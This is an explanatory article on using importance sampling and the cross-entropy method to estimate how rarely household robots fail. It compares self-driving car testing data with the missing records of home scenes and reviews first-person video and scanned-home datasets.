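# Importance sampling for household robots without a known distribution of scenes

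## How importance sampling estimates rare failures, and where the base distribution enters

Importance sampling estimates how often a rare event happens. The tester makes the event happen much more often, counts the occurrences, and scales each one down to correct for the increase. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) traces its use for small probabilities back to work on nuclear shielding in 1950. Engineers have since applied it to communication networks, aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. A household robot that clears tables among people should also fail very rarely, and its makers need to estimate how often it does.

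The scaling down depends on knowing how often each situation occurs in ordinary use. Developers of self-driving cars can estimate this roughly from traffic logs. Nobody has an equivalent record of where glasses, toys and sleeping cats are found in homes, and little such data exists even for factories.

A robot's policy is the program that turns its observations into actions, usually a trained neural network. A scene is everything outside the policy that a test starts with or encounters along the way, including rooms, objects, lighting, people, animals, and the requested task. A rollout is one run of a policy in one scene, whether in a simulator or a real kitchen. It ends in success or failure, and the tester defines failure beforehand. The base distribution P, which much of the literature calls the nominal distribution, gives the probability of each scene in ordinary use. The failure probability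 p is the chance that a rollout fails when its scene is drawn from P.

A scene need not settle the outcome, since a gripper can slip on one attempt and hold on the next. So let f(x) stand for the chance that the policy fails in scene x. Then

p = Σ P(x) f(x),

where the sum runs over all scenes. *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2018) has the same definition for engineering simulators with randomness inside them, and Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, adopt it for trained agents.

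### Plain random testing

The direct way to estimate p is to draw n scenes from P, run the policy once in each, and report the share that fail. The answer is right on average and very noisy when p is small. A single rollout counts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the share over n rollouts has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters is the size of this error relative to p, because an error of one in a thousand is harmless if p is a half and ruinous if p is one in ten thousand. Dividing by p and solving for n gives, for a relative error e and a small p,

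n ≈ 1 / (p e²).

Ten percent error therefore takes 100/p rollouts. Put differently, the tester has to wait for about a hundred failures, however rare they are.

Uesato and colleagues point out that it takes at least 100 million test miles to be reasonably confident that a car causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. Testing in simulation takes fewer resources, but still too many. After 300,000 episodes of training, their simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so observing a hundred falls would take about 11 million episodes, more than thirty times as many as the training took.

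A small invented example shows the same thing at home. Suppose a glass stands near a table edge in 1% of scenes. The robot fails in 2% of those scenes, and in one in a million of the rest. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000201,

or about 2.01 failures in 10,000 rollouts. Ten percent relative error takes about 500,000 plain rollouts. Some 495,000 of them would have no glass near the edge, and the whole lot of those would produce, on average, half a failure.

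### Overweighting the dangerous scenes

Importance sampling replaces P with a proposal distribution Q, which the tester tilts towards trouble. Each rollout then carries an importance weight, W(x) = P(x)/Q(x). If Q produces some kind of scene ten times as often as ordinary life does, a failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. With F = 1 for a failure and F = 0 for a success, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(xᵢ) Fᵢ.

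The estimator's expected value does not depend on Q. Each term of the sum has the expectation Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x), where Q cancels and leaves Σ P(x) f(x), which is p. The estimator is therefore unbiased, provided that Q(x) is above zero wherever P(x) f(x) is above zero. This means the proposal must be able to produce every scene that occurs in ordinary use and can go wrong. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005), the standard introduction, gives the condition in this form, as does *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024), a recent paper on robots and vehicles. The proposal can leave out scenes that never fail without biasing the estimate, but if it leaves out scenes that do fail, the estimate will be too low and the error will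 not be visible in the results.

Back to the glass. Let the tester put one near the edge in half of all rollouts and otherwise keep scenes in their usual proportions. The weight of a glass scene is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the weight of any other scene is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average squared value of a weighted outcome is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.000001 × 1.98² ≈ 0.00000596.

Subtracting p² gives the variance of one rollout. Dividing that variance by p²e² gives the number of rollouts needed for a relative error of e. For a relative error of ten percent, that is about 15,000 rollouts, a reduction of more than thirtyfold.

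In a typical batch of 15,000 scenes, about 150 of the 7,500 glass scenes end in failure. Each failure counts 0.02, so the estimate is 3 divided by 15,000, or 2 in 10,000. Fewer than one batch in a hundred contains a failure without a glass, but that failure counts as much as 99 failures with a glass and raises the estimate by two thirds. This rare event accounts for a third of the variance. Weighted estimates are often nearly always stable, with the remaining error concentrated in a few heavily weighted outcomes. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that the same method that makes an intractable problem easy can also give infinite variance.

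When the scene fully determines the outcome, as in a simulator where the tester also sets every source of noise, the best proposal Q is P restricted to the failing scenes and rescaled. Every weight then equals p, so the estimate has zero variance and a single rollout gives p exactly. As de Boer and colleagues point out, writing this proposal down requires already knowing p, so it serves as a target for choosing Q.

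When outcomes vary from run to run, the best choice of Q changes. Uesato and colleagues prove that the variance is smallest when Q is proportional to P(x)√f(x). For the glass, this means placing one near the edge in 59% of rollouts, which reduces the number of rollouts required to about 14,200, so the half-and-half split was already close to the best available. Without the square root, a tester would choose scenes in proportion to their contribution to failures, P(x)f(x), and would put the glass near the edge in 99.5% of rollouts. A failure anywhere else would then carry a weight of about 200, and the variance would be exactly that of plain testing. Most batches would still give a sensible estimate, but very rarely one would give an absurd estimate.

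Because f is unknown in advance, Uesato and colleagues train a neural network to predict it, using data from earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often and so supply more examples of failure. They then sample from the proposal by drawing scenes from P and keeping each one with probability √f. In the easier task of finding any failure, the predictor cut the number of episodes by a factor of 198 for simulated driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, in the median case. The method works as long as the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions.

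### The cross-entropy method

The most common way to find a proposal, the cross-entropy method, starts without a predictor. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and, over several rounds, moves the parameters towards the worst outcomes found so far. The method is named after its measure of fit, the Kullback–Leibler distance or cross-entropy between the ideal proposal and a member of the family.

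In the first round, the proposal Q is P. The tester draws a batch of scenes, runs them, and scores each rollout by how near it came to failure. The tester then sets a provisional threshold so that a fixed share of the batch, typically the worst 1 to 10%, lies beyond it. Next, the tester refits the proposal's parameters to those worst cases, weighting each by P/Q so that the current proposal's bias does not compound from round to round. The next batch, drawn from the new proposal, comes closer to failure, so the threshold moves up. The rounds repeat until the threshold reaches the real definition of failure. The tester then draws a fresh, larger sample from the final proposal and uses it to compute p̂.

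De Boer and colleagues estimate how often the shortest route across a network of five links is longer than 2. The length of each link follows an exponential distribution, and the parameters are the five mean lengths. They made 1,000 draws in each round and kept the worst 10%, with the following results.

| Quantity | Start (P) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
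| Threshold | – | 0.58 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.92 | 2.00 |
| Mean length, link 1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Mean length, link 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.42 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Mean length, link 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mean length, link 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Mean length, link 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The first link becomes nearly seven times as long on average as in ordinary use, while the third hardly changes, presumably because its length has little to do with whether a route is long. A final sample of 100,000 gave an estimate of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Plain sampling needed 100 million draws for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long.

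The procedure depends on the score because, with only pass or fail results, a first batch of 1,000 household scenes from the glass example would contain no failures about four times in five, leaving nothing to fit. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) find in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that work on cars and aircraft mostly uses the miss distance as the score. This is the closest approach between the vehicle and whatever it should not hit. A robot arm and a glass also have a miss distance, but it is harder to say what "nearly failed" would mean for other household failures, such as misunderstanding a request.

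Long rollouts are also a problem. If people move around while the robot works, randomness enters at every time step, and the weight of a rollout becomes a product of one ratio per step. A ratio of just 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of random quantities. They use a neural network that chooses each disturbance based on the current state, so it only has to learn one step at a time.

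### Missing a whole kind of failure

Adaptive methods learn from the failures they have found, so they can permanently miss a kind of failure that doesn't appear in the early rounds. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network of five components connects two points. The connection breaks if component 3 fails, which has probability 0.001, or if both components in either of two pairs fail, where each component fails with probability 0.03. The three routes to failure are about equally likely, and the total failure probability is 0.0028.

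They ran an improved version of the cross-entropy method on it, with 1,000 draws a round. The chance that component 3 does not fail in any of the first 1,000 draws is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.37. When that happens, the refit gives its failure a probability of zero, so no later round can produce one and the estimate leaves out more than a third of the true probability. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates clustered around three peaks, depending on whether the final proposal had lost none, one or two of the routes.

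Scenes with a glass near the edge can drop out of testing in the same way. A first round of 100 scenes drawn from P has a 37% chance of containing none. An update fitted only to those 100 scenes then sets the share of scenes with a glass near the edge to zero. However long testing continues, the estimate converges to one failure in a million, although the true rate is 200 times higher.

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate even when the proposal gives every failure some probability. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* for a scene described by a single bell-curve variable, with failures in both tails and a proposal centred on one of them. For example, suppose the robot fails above 4 or below −3 standard deviations, and the proposal is centred on 4. The true failure rate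 is about 1.4 in 1,000, but the estimate settles at about 3 in 100,000, more than forty times too low. The estimator is technically unbiased because the proposal can draw from the other tail, but it does so only about once in a trillion draws. The weighted outcomes in the sample vary little, which testers usually take as a sign of accuracy, so the tester reports the low figure with confidence.

There are partial remedies. Chan and colleagues add a Bayesian prior that keeps the probability of every component state above zero. With this prior, the method found all three routes in most of the 500 repetitions, and the average bias fell below half a percent. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) handles an unknown number of separate failure regions by starting with a generous number of components in the proposal, about 20, and pruning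 the redundant ones along the way. It also mixes in a heavy-tailed distribution that reaches distant scenes and whose share shrinks over the rounds.

### Defensive mixtures and certified bounds

The oldest safeguard is also the simplest. Hesterberg proposed drawing a fixed share λ of the scenes from P itself and the rest from a failure-seeking distribution Q₀:

Q(x) = λP(x) + (1 − λ)Q₀(x).

Since Q(x) can never fall below λP(x), no weight can exceed 1/λ. He called this a defensive mixture. The limit on the weights keeps the variance to at most about 1/λ times that of plain testing, however poorly Q₀ is chosen. He generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5. Including draws from P can sacrifice little of the gain from a good proposal. In his test on a tail probability of 1%, a well-placed proposal alone cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 36. The factor was still 33 with a tenth of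 the draws from P, and 19 with half of them from P.

The half-and-half glass test is a defensive mixture. It is equivalent to drawing 50.5% of scenes from P and adding a glass near the edge in all the others, so its largest weight is 1/0.505, the 1.98 given above.

The mixture protects against unknown failures only as well as a plain test with λn rollouts would. In the two-tailed example, 10,000 draws with λ = 0.1 include 1,000 from P. On average, 1.35 of these land in the neglected tail, each with a weight near 10, so the tester will probably notice the failures there. The tester would still miss a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary scenes.

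Bounded weights have a second use, since they allow a guarantee from a finite number of rollouts. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one for control systems. Let V be the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W_max the largest possible weight. Then, with confidence 1 − β,

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)).

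A bound of this sort takes far more rollouts than an estimate does. For the typical batch of 15,000 rollouts with the glass, the bound at 95% confidence is near 1.4 in 1,000, seven times the true value, and almost all of the excess comes from the last term. Plain testing with the same number of rollouts would show about three failures, which gives a standard binomial bound of around 5 in 10,000, so importance sampling gives the looser bound here. The last term shrinks as 1/n, though, and the two bounds are about equal at around a million rollouts. On a benchmark of cars braking in adaptive cruise control, Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound approached the true value at nearly that rate, compared with 1/√n for the binomial bound.

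Arief and colleagues estimate an upper bound on p instead of p itself. They train a classifier to find a region of scenes that is certain to contain every failing scene, along with some that don't fail, and then estimate the probability of that region. The certainty depends on the assumption that any scene more extreme than a failing one also fails. That is plausible for speeds and braking distances, but it is hard to say what "more extreme" would mean for the arrangement of a kitchen counter.

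### The number that testing does not supply

A tester who only wants to find a failing scene does not need a base distribution. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification and distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen. Those two tasks do need the base distribution, P. Every importance weight has P as its numerator. The cross-entropy method starts from P and uses it to compute the weights in each round, and a defensive mixture draws some of its samples from P. A certified bound applies only to the failure probability under P.

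All of this work takes P as given. Arief and colleagues treat the robot or vehicle as a black box but assume that the tester knows the distribution of its inputs. Delecki and colleagues write that the distribution typically comes from real-world data or expert knowledge, and the survey by Corso and colleagues lists the same two sources. In the experiments, P is often chosen for convenience. Uesato and colleagues start their humanoid from a fixed distribution of standing poses. In the cruise-control benchmark of Dietrich and colleagues, every starting condition in the set under test is equally likely, which is adequate for comparing two bounds but is not a realistic description of traffic.

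In the glass example, 7,500 rollouts with a glass near the edge give a good estimate of the 2%, the robot's failure rate in those scenes. No number of rollouts can estimate the 1%, the share of people's tables that have a glass near the edge. That figure was used to set both weights before the first rollout, and a different figure would change the final estimate without changing the outcome of any test. Plain testing in a simulator has the same problem, because the share of its scenes with a glass near the edge only reproduces the figure that somebody typed in.

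## What driving records supply and homes lack

Researchers who test self-driving cars can measure much of their base distribution because traffic happens in public and people have recorded it for years, but they still fill in some of the distribution by hand.

### Lane changes in Ann Arbor

An early example, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016), covers a single maneuver, in which another car cuts in ahead. Its data came from a field trial in Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles by April 2015. Ninety-eight of the vehicles carried a camera system that tracked the lane markings and the distance to the car ahead, and these recorded 403,581 lane changes.

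The researchers kept the 173,692 cases in which the gap was shrinking as the other car crossed the line. They described each one with three numbers: the speed of the car cutting in, the gap behind it, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the rate at which it shrinks. The gap turned out to depend very little on speed. At a given speed, the gap and the time to collision were also nearly independent. The base distribution therefore splits into three pieces that a tester can fit separately:

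P(scene) = P(speed) × P(gap) × P(time to collision | speed).

For the speed they used the recorded frequencies. For the other two they fitted standard curves, after comparing 17 types.

They then tested a simulated car with cruise control and emergency braking, using the cross-entropy method to shift the gaps and times towards more dangerous values. Estimating the car's crash rate took about 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million miles of ordinary driving for the same precision. Across conflicts, crashes and injuries, the method was about 2,000 to 20,000 times faster.

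Much of that gain comes from simulating only the lane changes and skipping the uneventful driving between them. A closing lane change happened once every 7.6 miles. For conflicts, where the test car merely comes too close, importance sampling cut the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. Skipping the driving in between accounts for the remaining factor of about 170.

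The fitted curves are least accurate in the tails, where the crashes are. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, point out that a single curve mostly fits ordinary driving, because that makes up most of the data. They cut the range into segments, weight each segment by its observed share of the data, and fit a separate curve to each. This describes the tails of the recorded data better, but it can't add events that nobody recorded.

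Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, make up for missing data with a theory of driver behavior. They assume that drivers care about distance, time to collision and progress, and they vary how closely drivers follow each aim, including drivers who act against it. The model can then generate reckless cut-ins that the data lacks. But it generates them at the right rate only if the theory holds for rare behavior, where there is the least data to check it.

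### A highway of imitated drivers

Three numbers are too few to describe a busy highway, where several drivers react to the test car and to each other. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) built a base distribution for that case in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They began with data because, they write, the probability of a dangerous event is "only meaningful insofar as the base distribution" of road conditions and human driving can be estimated.

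The data were US Department of Transportation videos of highway traffic, including a recording of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California. That recording covers about 500 meters of eastbound road on April 13, 2005, according to the Federal Highway Administration's description, *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset*.

O'Kelly's team trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in the videos. One network drives while a second learns to distinguish its driving from the human driving, and the first gets a reward when the second classifies that driving as human. The team trained an ensemble of such drivers and fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer. Each draw from this distribution gives a slightly different style of human driving.

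The starting conditions had a weaker basis. O'Kelly and colleagues assumed them, drawing each car's position, angle and speed from a smooth distribution between limits they had chosen, such as 10 to 20 meters per second for initial speed. So in one of the best-documented examples in the field, part of P came from video and part from the researchers' judgment.

Each rollout put the test car among five imitated drivers on about 2 kilometers of simulated Interstate 80. The safety score was the shortest time to collision during the run. The cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. For a policy that steers mainly by lidar, a laser range sensor, the estimates per million rollouts and their standard errors were as follows.

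| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | Plain, 100,000 rollouts | Importance sampling, 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 100 ± 32 | 66 ± 15 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

Importance sampling helps with the rarest events but gains nothing at 0.20, where events are about 150 times as common. At 0.19, its estimate is a fifth lower than the long plain run's, a gap of more than two standard errors. The gap could be chance, but a proposal that misses some failures would also produce it.

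The gain looks small beside the factors of thousands for lane changes, partly because it doesn't count skipped miles. The search is also much harder, with about 500 parameters compared with three in the lane-change study. The researchers kept the proposal close to the average imitated driver so that the weights would stay stable and the drivers believable.

The learned proposal boxed in the test car and sped up the cars behind it by 20%. It also produced many sideswipes, mainly because the researchers measured time to collision from the center of the car, which made a hit from the side score as worse than one from the front or rear.

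Such recordings do not show how people behave around automated cars, as O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, and more video of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem. Their simulated drivers react to the test car, but they learned to react from recordings of people driving among other human drivers. If people cut in more often on a car that they know will brake, then P depends on the car under test.

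In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied the approach to openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods need. Customers had by then driven more than 10 million highway miles with the system. At that rate they would have had about 8,000 failures, but the researchers knew of no public discussion of incidents.

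Several differences between the simulation and real driving could explain the figure. Human drivers supervise the real system and can step in, and most of the real cars have a radar that the simulator lacked. Every simulated run also started among five other cars, which isn't true of every mile of highway driving. A reader can't tell how much each difference contributes, and so can't convert the figure into a failure rate for ordinary driving. Norden and colleagues call learning the base distribution a challenging open problem.

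### Why roads can be measured

Lanes, signs and traffic law keep cars in a few arrangements, and a car can be described by its position, heading and speed. Three numbers were therefore enough to describe a cut-in usefully.

Roads are also shared. The drivers whose lane changes appear in the Michigan data were mostly strangers passing an instrumented car, and their behavior is relevant to every carmaker whose vehicles use similar roads. An outsider can even record traffic without driving in it. The federal program that made the Emeryville recording also made one in Los Angeles, where it put eight cameras on top of a 36-story building and extracted the position of every vehicle ten times a second.

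Driving also has a common unit, the mile, for comparing field trials, simulations and accident statistics, and governments already count the miles people drive. Zhao and colleagues calculate from 2013 figures that Americans drove about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash and 99 million miles per fatal crash. A developer can therefore compare a vehicle's estimated failure rate with the crash rate people already accept from human drivers.

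### Miles driven in service

Every mile a car drives in ordinary service is a draw from P, the distribution of scenes that such driving produces, so nobody has to write P down or calculate importance weights. With enough miles, a developer could in principle count crashes instead of modeling traffic.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, comes closest to having enough mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction. The mileage is still too small to compare fatal crashes separately, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance at the 2013 national rate.

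The benchmark for human drivers starts from police reports and mileage data for the same areas and road types. The company then adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report, and weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. It can't also weight the rate by time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because even in the United States the public mileage data are annual averages.

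An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found similar results in crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% below that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own more recent figure of 82%. The institute could not calculate a rate for any other operator because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage.

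Tesla has published totals with much less detail. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the company's robotaxis had passed one million miles without a safety monitor by September 3. Average drivers have about two police-reported crashes in that distance, so almost any record of that length would be consistent with a wide range of crash rates. In December the company announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

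Waymo has the best record of ordinary use of any developer, but it still relies on a good deal besides P when deciding whether to release new software. Its mileage is not the main argument for a release, because earlier versions drove those miles. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve criteria that the company applies before a release, and treats the crash record afterwards as a check on the prediction made beforehand. One criterion is a predicted collision rate, which combines collisions and near misses from testing and past service with simulations of how such events could have gone. Others cover, for example, rare high-injury situations and cybersecurity. The company weighs the twelve criteria by judgment and does not combine them into one failure probability.

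### What a record of homes would have to hold

For a robot that clears tables, the equivalent of the Michigan data would include how often each scene occurs and enough detail to rebuild it in a simulator.

Layout is the easiest part of a home to record, because walls, stairs and heavy furniture stay put for months and one scan captures most of them. The scan would miss a chair pulled out at dinner, a door left ajar, and the glare on a glass table when the robot is working.

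Small objects in a home move many times a day, and a few centimeters can change the risk of an accident. A sleeve or gripper that brushes a glass 2 centimeters from the edge of a table may knock it off, but the same touch would not at 20 centimeters. Some important objects are also out of sight, like a knife at the bottom of a sink full of suds.

Contents and materials are even harder, because a camera often can't detect them. A mug may be empty or full of hot tea. Thin crystal and clear plastic can look the same in a picture but need different grips. Someone would have to lift and label these objects while the household was using them.

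People at home don't move in lanes, and may turn around holding a pan or reach across the robot's arm for the salt. A record would need to include their movements and some indication of whether they had noticed the robot. As with drivers, they may behave around a robot in ways that are missing from recordings made before it arrived. Animals also move around, and the robot may mistake a cat asleep in a laundry basket for laundry.

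Lane-change data has no close counterpart to the task requests a household robot receives. A passenger gives a car a destination, but a person tells a household robot to "put that away", and the record has to include what "that" was. Few such requests exist so far because few homes have a robot that could carry them out. People will also ask for different things once they learn what the robot does well.

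Scenes in a home also change over time. A dinner table looks different at seven in the evening than at three in the morning, and a week of recording in March doesn't show the home at Christmas. The robot's schedule determines which of these scenes belong in P. If the robot tidies well, it also changes the scenes it will meet the next day.

Knowing how often each item occurs would not be enough, because the items depend on one another. Suppose a glass stands near the edge in 1% of scenes and a toddler is in the room in 5%. If the two were independent, they would occur together in 1 of every 2,000 scenes. But if parents move glasses away from the edge when a toddler is present, and this lowers the share from 1% to 0.1% in those scenes, the two occur together in only 1 of every 20,000. In another home, the toddler may put the glass there, which would make the combination more common than independence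 predicts. Zhao's team could check their independence assumption against 173,692 lane changes, but nobody has comparable data from kitchens.

### Why nobody collects it

Repeated visits to the same homes add less information than their number suggests. Estimating a 1% share to within 10% takes about 10,000 independent observations. A cheaper plan would be to visit 100 homes 100 times each, but people are consistent, and a household that leaves glasses near the edge today will probably do so next week. If ρ is the correlation between two visits to the same home and m is the number of visits to each, then n observations are worth only

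n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented but modest ρ of 0.2, the 10,000 visits are worth about 480, and the error on the 1% share rises from 10% to about 45%. That is for a single glass, before anyone asks about toddlers.

Traffic can be filmed from a rooftop, but recording a kitchen also requires sensors inside the home, the agreement of everyone who lives there, and some arrangement for guests and children. Sarkar and Czarnecki describe data on road users as often too expensive or intrusive to collect, even though those people are in public. Households that agree to constant recording are probably unusual, and they may tidy up for the camera. People are most likely to switch it off during the scenes a tester most wants, such as a drunken party or a family argument.

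It is also unclear who would pay to record homes. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate that field trials of cars cost at least $10 million, but many companies can use the results because their cars drive on the same roads. A record of one family's kitchen is useful to a manufacturer only as part of a large and varied collection, which competitors could use just as well if it were public.

Household robots also have no agreed unit equivalent to the mile driven. Failures could reasonably be counted per hour, per task or per object handled, but a slow robot looks safer per hour than per task. For the same reason, there is no human benchmark. Hospitals count some household injuries, and surveys give rough hours of housework, but there is no standard count of how many glasses people break per hundred tables cleared. A manufacturer that measured its robot's failure rate exactly would still have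 little to compare it with.

### Factories

For a robot that takes over a station in a typical factory robot cell, the factory's own logs could supply a usable P. Parts arrive in known positions, the lighting stays constant, and fences or sensors keep people away. The work divides naturally into cycles, and machines can log every cycle and every fault.

Outside testers rarely get to see factory logs. The logs can reveal production volumes, defect rates and stoppages, which a manufacturer has good reason to keep from competitors and customers. Plants that make similar products may also arrange the work differently, so one company's logs would be only a rough guide to another's.

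The larger problem is that the automatic logs contain the least data on the work a new robot would do. Engineers automated the regular tasks first and left people to do jobs such as threading cables, handling soft materials and sorting out jams, which makers of general-purpose robots now hope to take on. A log of a million successful picks from a fixed tray contains almost nothing about how a cable hangs when a worker reaches for it. First-person video of factory work is beginning to cover some of these tasks.

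## Measuring household scenes from video and scanned homes

Companies that train robots have begun paying people to film their housework, and a tester could count scenes in that footage much as Zhao's team counted lane changes. In September 2026 the AI company Reka (2026) completed the release of RekaDaily-10k, 10,865 hours of first-person video. Paid collectors filmed it on phones, mostly in their own homes, while doing laundry, putting away groceries and clearing tables. They worked without a script, left tasks half done and came back to them, and were interrupted when other people walked in.

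People already fund this footage to train robots, so it doesn't need separate funding for testing. It also comes from thousands of kitchens, and the number of homes matters more than the number of hours. If the 10,000 visits in the earlier example were five to each of 2,000 homes instead of a hundred to each of 100, they would be worth about 5,600 independent observations, and the error on the share of scenes with a glass near the edge would fall from 45% to 13%. Driving researchers have worked with fewer sources. Zhao's lane-change data, for example, came from 98 cars.

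For *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020), 32 people recorded with a head-mounted camera every time they entered their own kitchen. The footage shows them searching for items and changing their minds halfway, which people don't do when they follow instructions, according to *Scaling Egocentric Vision* (2018). For *HD-EPIC* (2025), nine people recorded all their kitchen activity for at least three consecutive days, and the annotations record how objects move through the kitchen in three dimensions.

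Scanned homes supply geometry that a moving camera captures poorly, such as the exact height of a table or the gap between a counter and a refrigerator. *The Replica Dataset* (2019) reports that Matterport3D contains 90 houses with 2,056 rooms and 50,811 labeled objects, or about 25 objects per room. *RoboShape* (2026) counts 1,513 single-room scans in ScanNet and 1,661 scenes in ARKitScenes, which was recorded with mobile laser scanners. HM3D covers more buildings than Matterport3D, and ScanNet++ records rooms in finer detail than ScanNet. A tester could take the rooms from the scans and the clutter from the video.

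### How much of the footage shows homes

The best-known collection of everyday video is *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 931 people in nine countries to wear cameras for one to ten hours at a time. Much larger collections have followed, mostly from workplaces. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* has 100,405 hours of manual labor, sorted by factory and worker, and an earlier release, *Egocentric-10K*, has 10,000 hours from factories. *EgoLive* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,680 hours from home services, shops and other workplaces. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) released 10,124 hours of mostly skilled work in November. The largest collection covered here with a published breakdown by setting is the one that *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (Dong, Bagchi and colleagues, 2026) used to train video-prediction models.

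| Collection | Hours | People | Places | Household footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 (extended version) | 100 | 37 | 45 kitchens | All, kitchens only |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 931 | 74 locations | Mixed with work, leisure and travel |
| EgoLive | 1,680 | Recruited operators | Homes, shops, pharmacies | Part |
| RekaDaily-10k | 10,865 | Paid collectors | Thousands of kitchens | Most |
| HubEgo-100K, first release | 10,124 | 12,227 | 15,548 | 17.4% of hours |
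| Corpus used by Dong and colleagues | 30,012 | 14,019 | 116 types of place | 8.3% of clips labeled "home" |
| Egocentric-10K | 10,000 | About 2,100 | Factories | None |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | About 14,200 | Factories | None |

The worker counts for the two factory collections are total hours divided by average hours per worker. HubEgo-100K counts a person's kitchen and workshop as two places.

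Household video is a small share of these collections but still amounts to about 1,760 hours in HubEgo-100K and about 2,500 hours labeled "home" in the 30,000-hour corpus. The domestic share of that corpus is probably higher than the 8.3% labeled "home", because kitchens and bedrooms have separate labels. Another 26.9% of HubEgo-100K's hours show trades done in homes, such as sewing at home or plumbing in a client's bathroom. A tester could use the rooms in that footage, though probably not the activities.

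For a factory robot, the quality of the footage is a bigger problem than the amount. Egocentric-100K's video is 456 by 256 pixels, so a 5-millimeter cable half a meter from the camera is only one or two pixels wide.

### From a recording to a distribution

Before a tester can estimate probabilities from video, someone has to turn it into a list of scenes. Software first has to find the objects. The EgoLive pipeline detects the wearer's hands and whatever they are handling, tracks both from frame to frame, and outlines them. That suits robot training, but a tester would need another detector for objects that people leave alone, such as a glass at the far end of a table while someone wipes the near end.

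The next step is to work out where each object is in the room, which requires the camera's position and the distance to the object. Li and colleagues estimate distance from a pair of cameras. In a calibration room, their average error was 3 millimeters at half a meter and 18 millimeters at 3.5 meters, where about 40% of the measured points were off by more than 2 centimeters. A glass 2 centimeters from the edge is therefore easy to locate when the wearer is standing over it and hard to locate from across the room. The measurement is harder with HubEgo-100K, which comes from single phone cameras and has no calibration data.

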